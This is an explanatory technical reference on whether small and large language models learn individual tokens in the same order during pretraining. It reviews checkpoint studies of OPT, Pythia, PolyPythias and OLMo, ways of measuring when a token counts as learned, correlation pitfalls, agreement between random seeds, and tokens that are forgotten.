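# Consistency of token-level learning order across language model sizes

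## What learning order is, and which models allow it to be studied

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. The model's predictions improve over billions of tokens, but some tokens become predictable very early, others much later, and some never do. A model's learning order is the ranking of tokens by when the model learns them.

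This reference is about whether models of different sizes (numbers of parameters) share that order. The question matters in practice because small models are cheap to train, and developers already use them to work out how to train larger ones. The Allen Institute for AI developed the training recipe for its Olmo 3 family on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to one of 32 billion (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A shared learning order would be one reason to expect such transfers to work.

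In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw," a model that has learned little more than word frequencies will already give "the" and "of" a fair probability. Predicting "Curie" requires having learned that it often follows "Marie", and predicting "Warsaw" requires a fact about Curie herself. The tokens in this sentence could therefore plausibly become predictable at quite different points in training.

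The usual measure is token loss, also called surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. If "Warsaw" had a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6 (with natural logarithms); at 0.5, the loss is 0.69. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of about 10.8 on each token. The average token loss on text kept out of training is the validation loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. A validation loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

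Validation loss falls fairly smoothly during training, but it is an average, so it doesn't show which tokens account for the fall. To find out, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters that developers save during training. Running every checkpoint over the same text yields a separate loss curve for each token. Researchers must also decide when to count a token as learned, and this choice can change the findings. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models learned a set of simple tasks in a consistent order when the threshold was a fixed accuracy, but not when it was relative to each model's own best score.

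### Three claims that often run together

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested checkpoints of six sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta, and concluded that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order. They also reported two separate findings: that the tokens on which a large model's loss has leveled off are roughly a superset of those for a small model, and that the curves of different sizes largely overlap when plotted against validation perplexity.

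- Claim A, the same order: among the tokens that both models learn, the ranking by learning time is the same.
- Claim B, nested sets: by the end of training, the larger model has learned everything that the smaller one has.
- Claim C, coinciding trajectories: the models' loss curves on the same tokens coincide once the horizontal axis shows a suitable measure of progress, such as validation loss, in place of training steps.

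An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose that a small and a large model each learn a few of the tokens p, q, r and s. The number after each token is the model's validation loss when it learned that token. Since validation loss falls during training, each list runs from the first token learned to the last.

| Claim that holds | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A only | p (5.0), q (4.0), r (3.5) | p (4.5), q (3.0), s (2.5) |
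| B only | p (5.0), q (4.0) | q (4.5), p (3.0), r (2.5) |
| C only, for averages | p (5.0), q (4.0), r (3.5) | q (5.0), p (4.0), s (3.5) |

In the first row, both models learn p before q, but the large model learns them at lower validation losses than the small model and never learns r. In the second row, the large model learns p and q in the opposite order from the small model, but it ends up having learned everything the small model has, plus r. The last row treats Claim C as Xia and colleagues plotted it, for groups of tokens. Both models have learned one token at a loss of 5.0, two at 4.0 and three at 3.5, so their averages match exactly even though the tokens behind those averages differ.

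Claim C is much stronger when it applies to every token separately. If each token's curve were the same in both models and validation loss always fell, both models would learn the tokens in the same order over the part of the scale they share, given a fixed criterion. Claim A would then hold for that part. Claim B would also follow if the larger model finished at a lower loss and forgot nothing. However, Xia and colleagues found that models do forget some tokens, whose loss rises again during training. An overlap between average curves is therefore weak evidence for Claim A or Claim B.

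The claims also have different uses. If Claim A holds, a small model's training history indicates what a large model will learn next, but not when. If Claim B holds, what a small model has learned by the end of training is a lower bound on what a large model will have learned by the end of its own. Only Claim C would let someone convert one model's learning curve into another's.

### The model families

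A model's final weights show what it has learned but not when it learned it. Testing Claims A and C therefore requires checkpoints saved during training from several sizes of one design, but most developers publish only the final weights.

EleutherAI, an open research group, built the Pythia family for this kind of work, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the smaller sizes with new seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and, usually, the order of its data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's family before Olmo 3. Two smaller collections appear in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025): Open-GPT2, which other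 researchers trained to the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, and Parc, which Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves.

In the table, M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion. A step is one update of the parameters, and the batch size is the number of tokens the model processes per step.

| Family | Sizes | Checkpoints | Training data | Same order and batch size for all sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
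| OPT | 125M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B and 175B in the study by Xia and colleagues | 18 to 36 per size; mostly every 4,000 steps, wider late in training for the three smallest | 300B tokens, 180B of them unique | Same data, order not established; batches of 0.5M to 4M tokens |
| Pythia | Eight sizes from 70M to 12B; later also 14M and 31M | 154 per model: step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | 300B tokens of the Pile, an English collection | Yes; 2M-token batches |
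| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M; nine extra seeds each | 154 per run, spaced as in Pythia | As Pythia | Same batch size; order changes with the seed |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B (a 1B model also exists) | Thousands across the family; spacing not established | 4.05T, 5.6T and 6.6T tokens, mostly web pages | Order not established; batches of 4M tokens for 7B, 8M for the others |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | All intermediate checkpoints; spacing not established | 5.93T and 5.5T tokens in the main stage | Order not established; batches of 4M and 8M tokens |
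| Open-GPT2 | 117M, 345M; five seeds each | About 600 per run | OpenWebText, a web collection | Order not established |
| Parc | 130M to 169M, in three architectures; six seeds each | 73 per run, over 4,000 steps | OpenWebText | Same sequences at the same steps in all three architectures |

Of these, Pythia gives the cleanest comparison between sizes. At step 10,000, every model in the suite has been trained on the same 21 billion tokens in the same order, so if the 12B model has learned a token by then and the 70M model has not, the training data cannot explain the difference. The learning rate (the size of each parameter update) still varies along with model size, and Biderman and colleagues gave the 70M model a peak rate about eight times that of the 12B model. They also recommend measuring size without the parameters that convert tokens to and from the model's internal representation.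 By that measure, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, compared with 170 times by nominal size. In the first version of Pythia, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models also used batches twice as large as the other models did. EleutherAI replaced that version on March 31, 2023, so earlier results may rest on the older models.

Agreement between Pythia sizes could partly reflect the data order they share. If a run of articles about Warsaw arrived around step 30,000, for example, several sizes might learn the same facts just afterwards, even if they would have followed different orders on differently shuffled text. A later section covers tests of this explanation. PolyPythias provides the variation needed for such tests. Its training software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so runs with different seeds differ in the sequences themselves as well as in their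 order.

The extra seeds also make it possible to measure how much runs of the same size differ from one another. Van der Wal and colleagues compared such runs' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and found only moderate agreement at the end of training, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A similar level of disagreement between two sizes may therefore not be due to size. The extra seeds stop at 410M parameters. Above that, up to 12B, Pythia has only one run per size on each of the two versions of its data, the original and one with near-duplicates removed.

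OPT covers the widest range of sizes, with the largest model about 1,400 times the size of the smallest. All sizes trained on 300 billion tokens, but with different batch sizes: the 125M model took 600,000 steps of half a million tokens each, while the 13B and 30B models took 75,000 steps of 4 million. Comparing OPT models at the same step would therefore be a mistake, since after 2,000 steps the 125M model has trained on 1 billion tokens and the 13B model on 8 billion. Learning rates also differ between sizes. Any agreement in learning order across OPT sizes therefore holds despite training differences that Pythia's design removes, but disagreement is hard to attribute to size alone.

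The checkpoints for the bigger OPT models also largely miss the start of training. Xia and colleagues' first checkpoint for the 175B model is from step 4,000, after about 8 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues review work that found that various internal mechanisms form in Pythia models of every size between 2 and 10 billion tokens. If OPT develops similarly, most of this period is over before the 175B model's first checkpoint. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints cover this period well.

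The two OLMo families are closer to current practice. OLMo 2 32B trained on 22 times as many tokens as any Pythia model. But the OLMo 2 developers were trying to build good models, and they adjusted the recipe for each size. The peak learning rate rises and then falls with size (0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.0006), and the three models trained on different amounts of text. The 32B model also uses a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Because the 7B and 32B models used different batch sizes, they cannot have seen identical batches at each step, even if the stream of text was the same.

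The end of OLMo training should also be analyzed separately. After the main stage, the developers switched to a smaller, selected mix of data with more mathematics, so a token that becomes predictable there may do so because of the new data. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues ran this second stage three or four times per size and averaged the resulting weights. Each final model is therefore an average of several runs rather than the end of one, which matters for Claim B when comparing finished OLMo 2 models. The two Olmo 3 sizes are easier to compare in one respect, because they trained on nearly the same amount of text, but they are less than a factor of five apart, so they provide little evidence about a trend.

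The number of checkpoints a study uses also affects how finely it can track learning. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model from the first trillion training tokens of OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia, and two 7B models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. Gaps of tens of billions of tokens are small enough for the tasks in that study, but would be too large to capture any of the early learning of common words and word pairs.

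The Parc models are all about the same size but differ in architecture. Some are transformers, like every other family in the table, while the others use Mamba or RWKV, which process text differently. The Parc models serve as a control, showing how much of the learning order stays the same when the architecture changes but the data don't, though only over about the first 2 billion tokens.

Comparing model families is also harder because each one splits text into tokens differently. A loss of 3 per token in OPT is therefore not equivalent to a loss of 3 per token in Pythia. Michaelov and colleagues restricted their test set to words that form a single token in every model they used. For their small-scale tests, Ettinger and colleagues divided the loss on an answer by its length in bytes.

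The best-documented candidate for the largest model with public checkpoints is BLOOM, a multilingual family that reaches 176 billion parameters, though larger releases may exist. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues counted at least eight checkpoints for every BLOOM size, but only two for the OPT size with the fewest. Xia and colleagues got a fuller set of OPT checkpoints from the OPT team, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the 175B analysis. Among newer models, Ettinger and colleagues class Apertus and K2-V2, which both have 70B versions, as fully open, along with the smaller Marin models. Meta is the only company now building frontier models that is behind a family in the table, and its models there date from 2022. Applying the findings in the following sections to current systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be extrapolation.

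## How learning orders are measured and compared

To test whether models learn tokens in the same order, researchers reduce each token's loss curve to a learning time, or to a label such as "still learning", and then compare the results between models. Choices at either step can raise or lower the apparent agreement.

### From a loss curve to a learning time

Xia and colleagues fitted a straight line to each token's curve. They worked with perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability that the model gave it, so a probability of 0.05 is a perplexity of 20. Starting from some checkpoint j, such as the one 10% of the way through training, they divided each perplexity from there on by the one at j. They then fitted

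PPL(i) / PPL(j) = α + β · (i − j)

over every checkpoint i from j to the last. Here α is the height at which the line starts and β is its slope, the average change per checkpoint as a fraction of the starting perplexity. Suppose that a token's perplexity at five successive checkpoints is 20, 16, 13, 11 and 10. The ratios are 1, 0.8, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.5, and the slope is −0.125.

The slope's p-value is the chance of finding one at least this steep if the token had no trend. For the token above, it is about 0.005. Xia and colleagues used these cut-offs:

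- Downward trend ("still learning"): β is below 0 and its p-value is below 0.05.
- Upward trend ("forgetting"): β is above 0 and its p-value is below 0.05.
- Stagnated ("already learned"): the token shows neither trend, and its perplexities at the first and last checkpoints are both between 0.95 and 1.05 times the (geometric) average for the series.

These rules cover only about 60% of tokens. The rest have curves too wavy to fit any category, and Xia and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

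The method labels each token's curve but doesn't give a learning time, although repeating it from later starting points shows roughly when the curve goes flat. A token whose perplexity stays at 5,000 throughout training would count as "already learned", because the definition requires a flat curve but not a low one. Because a p-value depends on the number of data points, the same slope with the same noise is more likely to count as a trend in the 125M model, which has 36 checkpoints, than in the 13B model, which has 18.

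A fitted S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, does give a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, modeled each token's loss as a single drop from one plateau to another:

loss(a) ≈ P + Δ · [1 − σ(λ · (a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, a is the training step, and the four fitted parameters have direct meanings:

- τ is the learning time, the step at which the loss is halfway down.
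- λ is the sharpness of the drop. The middle 80% of it takes about 4.4/λ steps.
- Δ is the size of the drop, the starting plateau minus the final one.
- P is the final plateau, the loss that remains after the drop.

For example, a token with τ = 20,000, λ = 0.001, Δ = 6 and P = 1 starts at a loss of 7, passes 4 at step 20,000 and settles at 1. Most of the fall happens between steps 17,800 and 22,200. Wang and colleagues use this shape to pick out the main change in a noisy curve, and don't claim that losses follow it exactly. They let Δ be negative so that the fit can also describe a token whose loss rises.

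The simplest criterion sets the learning time at the first checkpoint where a model passes a threshold. The threshold can be fixed, such as a probability of 0.1 for every token in every model, or relative to the best level each model achieves. Liu and colleagues tried both versions on the accuracy of whole tasks. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) used a relative threshold for individual tokens in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They smoothed each token's loss curve and defined the token's "age of acquisition" as the point where the curve first fell halfway from the loss of random guessing to its minimum.

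Under a relative threshold, a weak model can count as having learned a token that it never predicts well. In the invented example below, random guessing gives a loss of 10.8.

| Training tokens | Weak model's loss | Strong model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2B | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| 4B | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 8B | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 16B | 7.0 | 0.7 |

The weak model's halfway point is a loss of 8.9, so by this criterion it learns the token by 2B, when it gives the token a probability of about 1 in 6,000. The strong model's halfway point is 5.75, which it reaches only by 8B. It therefore counts as learning the token later, even though its loss is lower at every checkpoint. With a fixed threshold of 2.3 (a probability of 0.1), the strong model learns the token by 8B and the weak model never does. The sigmoid's center has the same weakness as the relative threshold, because it marks the middle of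 a model's own drop in loss, however small that drop is. Anyone comparing models by τ should therefore check P as well.

Fixed thresholds have a different drawback. They mix up how late a model learns a token with how predictable that token is. Many tokens appear where the text could reasonably have continued in dozens of ways, and such a token may never reach a probability of 0.1, even if the model has learned everything it can from the context. But a fixed threshold does apply the same standard to both models, which a comparison between sizes needs.

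### Comparing two rankings

Suppose that a small and a large model learn five tokens, v to z, at the following points, in billions of training tokens.

| Token | Small model | Large model | Rank in small model | Rank in large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| z | never | 6 | 5 | 5 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tokens and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Only the ranks of x and y differ, by one each, so S is 2. With z ranked last in the small model, n is 5 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If z is dropped because the small model never learns it, n is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

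Claim A (the same order) is about tokens that both models learn, so the relevant figure is 0.8. The 0.9 also includes the models' agreement that z is hard. Published studies treat unlearned items differently. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model hadn't learned in one group at the end of its ranking. Wang and colleagues compared two training mixtures on synthetic arithmetic problems and kept only the 5,955 problems out of 10,000 that the model learned within the observed period in both runs.

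Ranking unlearned items last can have a much larger effect when there are many of them. If two models learn four tokens in opposite orders and neither learns another six, the correlation is −1 among the four, but about 0.85 when the other six are included and tied for last place in both rankings. A high correlation can therefore come entirely from agreement about what neither model learns, so it helps to report the correlation with and without the unlearned items, along with how many there are.

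Rank correlations also don't measure learning speed. If the large model learned every token in half the time, the correlation would still be 1. A test of Claim A requires this property, but it means rank correlations alone can't support Claim C, which concerns whether the curves coincide.

### What distorts the comparison

Widely spaced checkpoints can make tokens learned at different times appear tied, which can hide a real disagreement between models while also lowering their measured agreement. If the only checkpoints in the five-token example were at 4B, 8B and later, the small model would appear to learn v, w and x at the same time, and the large model would appear to learn v, w, x and y at the same time. The reversal of x and y would disappear, but the correlation, with z ranked last, would fall from 0.9 to about 0.79 because the two models would have different ties.

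Uneven checkpoint spacing is a particular concern for OPT. Xia and colleagues measure slope as change per checkpoint, but checkpoints are typically 2 billion tokens apart early in the 125M model's training and 10 billion apart later, compared with 16 billion throughout for the 13B model. They judged that the spacing shouldn't affect their analysis. That is reasonable for the direction of a clear trend, but the steepness of slopes isn't comparable between sizes. Chang and colleagues planned their checkpoints to avoid this sort of problem. They saved 222 per run, with gaps that grew steadily from 100 steps to 25,000, so coverage is finest early in training, when predictions change fastest.

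Losses on individual tokens also fluctuate, and some fall, rise and fall again, so a criterion based on the first crossing may record a temporary dip. Liu and colleagues guarded against this in one version of their analysis by requiring a task to stay above the threshold for three consecutive checkpoints. Chang and colleagues smoothed the loss curves and measured forgetting separately, as the sum of all rises in the smoothed curve. If a token's smoothed loss goes from 10 to 4, back up to 7 and then down to 3, its forgetting score is 3. With a fixed threshold of 5, this token has two possible learning times, one in each fall. Neither is obviously right, and a single sigmoid can't represent both falls.

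A common cause can also raise every correlation. Chang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that models tend to learn frequent tokens earlier. Suppose that half of a test set consists of frequent tokens and half of rare ones, and that two models learn all the frequent tokens before any of the rare ones. Even if each model learns the tokens within each half in an independent random order, the rank correlation will average 0.75. If the test set is instead divided into ten equal frequency bands, learned from most to least frequent, the correlation will average 0.99.

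The shared order would still be real, since both models would learn frequent tokens first, and Claim A would be close to true for the set as a whole. But researchers could learn little about the large model from the small one that they couldn't learn from token counts. To test whether the orders agree beyond the effect of frequency, they can compute the correlation among tokens of similar frequency, or first remove the part of each learning time that frequency predicts.

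### How far two runs of one size agree

Learning times also vary between runs that differ only in random seed. If the learning times of two 160M runs have a correlation of 0.8, those of a 160M and a 410M model should not be expected to correlate much more strongly. A correlation of 0.8 between the two sizes would then be no evidence that size affects the order, but it would indicate a real effect if runs of the same size had a correlation of 0.98.

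The correction for attenuation is a standard approximation for how much seed noise lowers the correlation between model sizes. The correlation between two single runs of different sizes is roughly the correlation between the sizes' underlying orders multiplied by the square root of the product of the two seed correlations. If the seed correlation is 0.84 at both sizes, the two runs would correlate at about 0.84 even if the underlying orders were identical. An observed correlation of 0.76 would suggest an underlying correlation of about 0.9.

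Chang and colleagues trained five models of 124M parameters, each with its own seed and data shuffle, and measured the age of acquisition of a million tokens in each. The ages had an average Pearson correlation of 0.84 between runs, calculated from their values rather than their ranks. Forgetting scores correlated at 0.79, and average losses over the last quarter of training at 0.98. Final losses were therefore much more consistent between runs than learning times, so a seed baseline for final losses would be too strict for learning times. The 0.84 also includes any agreement due to token frequency, and it applies to one small model size and a relative threshold. Runs of the same size probably reach similar minimum losses on most tokens, so the relative threshold is likely to distort this comparison less than comparisons between sizes.

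Two model sizes could agree more closely on learning order than two seeds of one size, because the original Pythia sizes share a data order and the PolyPythias seeds don't. Agreement between seeds is therefore not a strict upper limit on agreement between sizes. Pairing a small model with a large one that has a different seed makes the comparison fairer.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured stability in several ways, though they didn't calculate learning times for individual tokens. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to a moderate level and stayed there until the end of training. They suspect the peak arose because the models all began by picking the same wrong answers. Agreement between models isn't evidence of learning, which is one more reason to use a criterion that accounts for how good the predictions are.

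They also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech or the names of people and places, from a model's internal representations. For each size, they recorded the probes' scores on seven tasks throughout training. These scores correlated at 0.99 between sizes, on average. A measure of how efficiently the representations encoded the information correlated at 0.98, and a measure of how much the representations shifted between checkpoints correlated at 0.94. These correlations pool all tasks and checkpoints, so the 0.99 doesn't establish Claim A. Scores that start low and rise on every task will correlate highly even if the tasks improve in a somewhat different order at each size.

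In another analysis, Van der Wal and colleagues used only summary statistics of the parameters, such as the average size of the weights. They fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, and recorded when runs moved from one state to the next. The table gives the average training step of each move, in thousands, with the spread between seeds.

| Size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
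|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

Up to 160M, the timing of transitions differs by at most a few thousand steps between seeds of the same size. The second transition comes 24,000 steps earlier at 160M than at 31M, so size clearly affects its timing more than chance does. At 410M, seeds differ so much that an average over a few runs is unreliable for the first three transitions. The two runs left out of the 410M row, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. A study with only one 410M run could have drawn one of these and mistaken its problems for an effect of size.

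The states are hard to match between sizes because van der Wal and colleagues fitted them to each size separately, but they do carry over to some extent. When the researchers applied the states from the 31M, 70M or 160M models to the 410M runs, the time each run spent in each state accounted for at least 96% of the variation in final accuracy. With the states from the 14M models, the figure was 18%. However, these results come from only ten runs, two of which are outliers that probably account for much of the variation, and predicting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

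In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) took five seeds of each PolyPythias size and compared the probabilities that each pair of runs assigned to every possible next token, at 4,662 positions in held-out text. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible tokens of p · log(p/q), where p and q are the two runs' probabilities. It is zero if the runs make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

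Runs did not simply become more alike as they trained:

- Until about step 16, all runs gave nearly equal probability to every token and so were fairly similar.
- Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike, as they picked up how common each token is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart again as they began to use context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly came back together, and larger models did so faster.

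Runs of the smallest models barely reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Their loss fell throughout, so the runs improved at prediction without becoming much more alike. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have shaped the pattern. The learning rate doesn't explain all of the differences between sizes, because the three smallest sizes used the same learning rates and still differed in how well their seeds agreed.

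Fehlauer and colleagues chose this measure partly because correlations between losses can mislead. Two untrained models make nearly the same predictions, but their losses have a correlation near 0 because the tiny differences between them are random. Two models that both predict from word frequency alone can have a correlation near 1 even if one is far more confident than the other. With a fixed threshold, that difference in confidence could give the two models different learning times for the same token.

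Runs with different seeds ended up making similar predictions for frequent tokens and function words, such as determiners and prepositions, but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. The divergence measures how much predictions differ at a given step, not the order of learning, so it can't be converted into a ceiling like 0.84. But it suggests that the ceiling is lower for small models and for rare words. If a 14M and a 410M model learn rare nouns in different orders, it makes sense to first check how closely two 14M runs agree on those nouns.

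## Individual tokens: learned, still being learned, or forgotten

The most direct evidence on how models of different sizes learn the same tokens still comes from the OPT models. Xia and colleagues took 50 texts from a collection of Project Gutenberg books, kept the first 2,048 tokens of each, and tested the checkpoints of six model sizes on the resulting 102,350 predictions. They say that Wikipedia articles and subtitles gave similar results, but published only the book results.

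They labeled each token's curve as flat, falling or rising, using the cut-offs from the previous section. They then took all the tokens with a given label in one model and plotted their average perplexity in every model. Most of these labels describe training after the first 10%, or about 30 billion tokens for OPT.

### Tokens that stop improving

Tokens that were flat in the 1.3B model were also flat, on average, in the larger models, while those that were flat in the 175B model were still improving in the smaller ones. Xia and colleagues concluded that a larger model's flat tokens are roughly a superset of a smaller model's.

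Most flat tokens are prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the later pieces of words that the tokenizer splits. For example, OPT's tokenizer splits "Perpendicular" into "Per", "pend" and "icular", and the first two pieces make the third easy to predict. After 30 billion tokens of training, even a 1.3B model has trained on tokens like these a huge number of times. Token frequency could therefore explain part of the agreement between sizes.

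The result supports Claim B (nested sets) more directly than Claim A (the same order), because it compares the sets of tokens that two models have finished learning by a certain point, not the order of tokens within each set. Even if the sets were nested throughout training, the models could still have learned the tokens in opposite orders. Suppose a small model levels off on token p after 10 billion training tokens and on token q after 20 billion, while a large model levels off on q after 3 billion and on p after 5 billion. The large model's set always contains the small model's set, even though the models learned p and q in opposite orders.

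If the sets are nested at the 10% mark, the large model has finished learning every token that the small model has finished learning. A coarse division into early and late tokens would then be the same for both models, except for the tokens that only the large model has finished learning.

The result is also only approximate evidence for Claim B. A curve can be flat without being low, and because the comparison curves are averages, a flat one could combine tokens that improve with tokens that get worse. The comparison covers only the tokens that had leveled off after the first tenth of training, while Claim B is about everything a model has learned by the end.

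Xia and colleagues found that the average trend for the roughly 40% of tokens without a label wasn't consistent across model sizes. After the first 10% of training, the averages for the three smallest models rose slightly and then fell, while those for the three largest fell or stayed flat. This is weak evidence of a real difference between sizes, because each model's average covers a different set of unlabeled tokens. But the agreement between sizes applies to the tokens with the clearest trends, and might not extend to the rest.

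### Tokens that get worse

Every OPT size has tokens whose perplexity rises after the first 10% of training. Xia and colleagues tracked the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3B model and found that it first rose and then fell in the larger models. Perplexity also rose in the larger models on tokens where it rose in the 6.7B model, but only the 175B model brought it back down. The smaller models were mostly still improving on the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 175B model, although the 13B and 30B models started to get worse on them at the very end of training.

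These findings fit a single sequence in which a token improves, gets worse and then improves again, with larger models getting further through the sequence. The 1.3B model finishes training while these tokens are still getting worse, while a larger model trains long enough for them to improve again. A later section covers whether models of different sizes reach each stage at the same validation perplexity.

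Some of the rise in the 1.3B model could be a selection effect. Xia and colleagues chose tokens whose perplexity rose in that model, and because losses fluctuate, some of those tokens will have risen by chance. Selection explains the rise in the larger models less easily, because their curves didn't affect the choice of tokens. The shared rise is therefore better evidence than the rise in the 1.3B model alone.

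Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models first overfit to these tokens and later generalize better. They don't claim to know why, but say it could be an artifact of the data, the training objective or the optimization process. They also couldn't find out what the rising tokens have in common. They saw no obvious difference from the other tokens in part of speech or position in the text.

Rising tokens could be a problem for Claim B. If the 175B model is getting worse on a token while the 6.7B model is still improving, the smaller model might end up with the better prediction. But it might still be far behind, because the larger model could have started from a much lower perplexity. The trends alone don't show which happened, so a proper test would compare the two models' final perplexities on each token and count how often the smaller model's is lower.

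### What predicts early learning and forgetting

Chang and colleagues looked for properties that predict when a model learns a token and whether it forgets it. All five of their models have 124M parameters and the same design, so any conclusions about larger models would be extrapolation. The study can still show which regularities are strong enough to appear in every run of a small model.

Chang and colleagues trained the models on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, repeated about six times for a total of 33 billion. They then tested the models on ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out passages. Their runs end at roughly the amount of training where most of Xia and colleagues' labels begin, so the two studies mostly cover different periods of training.

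Early in these runs, the effect of frequency shows in the text the models produce. At step 100, after 3.3 million training tokens, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", commas or periods. By step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first".

To measure such effects for individual tokens, Chang and colleagues used the age of acquisition (the halfway point of a token's drop in loss) and the forgetting score (the sum of the rises in its loss). They used linear regression to predict these two measures and the average loss late in training, adding six properties of the token and its context one at a time. The table gives the additional percentage of the variation between tokens that each property explains.

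| Property, in the order added | Age of acquisition | Forgetting score | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token | 76.3 | 8.3 | 26.8 |
| Its probability given the previous four tokens (5-gram) | 0.1 | 14.9 | 32.5 |
| Number of preceding tokens | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average frequency of the preceding tokens | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Variety of contexts the token appears in | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
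| Part of speech and position within the word | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| All six together | 78.1 | 27.2 | 61.2 |

Frequency accounts for nearly all of the variation in age of acquisition that the six properties explain, and the other five together add less than two percentage points. Models learn more frequent tokens earlier. After controlling for the other properties, they learn nouns later than verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and they learn punctuation and interjections early. The correlation between age of acquisition and final loss is only 0.31, so models don't necessarily predict a token well because they learned it early.

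Tokens with a high 5-gram probability had slightly later ages of acquisition, although they should be easier to predict. Chang and colleagues think this comes from tokens that the models never really learned. Of the 122 tokens in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition, 96% had a loss that never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. Relative thresholds can give such tokens an early age of acquisition, which is the weakness described in the previous section.

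Forgetting depends on other properties. The 5-gram probability adds more to the regression than frequency does, so an unusual sequence of words is a better sign that a model will forget a token than the token's own rarity. Xia and colleagues may have failed to identify their rising tokens because they looked at parts of speech and positions, which add little in Chang and colleagues' regression. Calculating 5-gram probabilities for the rising tokens in OPT would be a simple check, although all six properties together leave more than 70% of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

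The 124M models also sometimes recover tokens they have forgotten. Among the million test tokens, 269 had a forgetting score in the top 5% and a final loss in the bottom 5%. For 92% of these, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits, which cuts the token's probability to less than a fifth, and later fell again. Small models can therefore recover tokens too, but in OPT, which tokens recover by the end of training depends on model size.

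These rises and falls are mostly consistent across training runs. For a typical token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run had its own initial weights and data order, so Chang and colleagues argue that many sudden changes can't be due to the particular text a model had just processed. They suggest that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. They also point out that a rise in loss isn't always a step backward, because a model may have moved probability to other equally reasonable continuations.

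Wang and colleagues extend the evidence on early learning to a larger model and more varied text. They trained a 1.5B model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including web pages, books, papers, mathematics and code. They then fitted a learning time to each token in a validation set and averaged these times within groups of tokens.

- By domain, books, papers and general web text came first. Mathematics and knowledge-heavy text were in the middle, followed by question answering, explicit reasoning and code, with code last of all.
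- By frequency, learning times fell steadily as tokens became more common, apart from small fluctuations.
- By context, tokens that the model could predict from the last few words came earliest, and tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context came latest. Wang and colleagues defined the context a token needs as the shortest stretch that recovers 90% of the model's performance with the full context.

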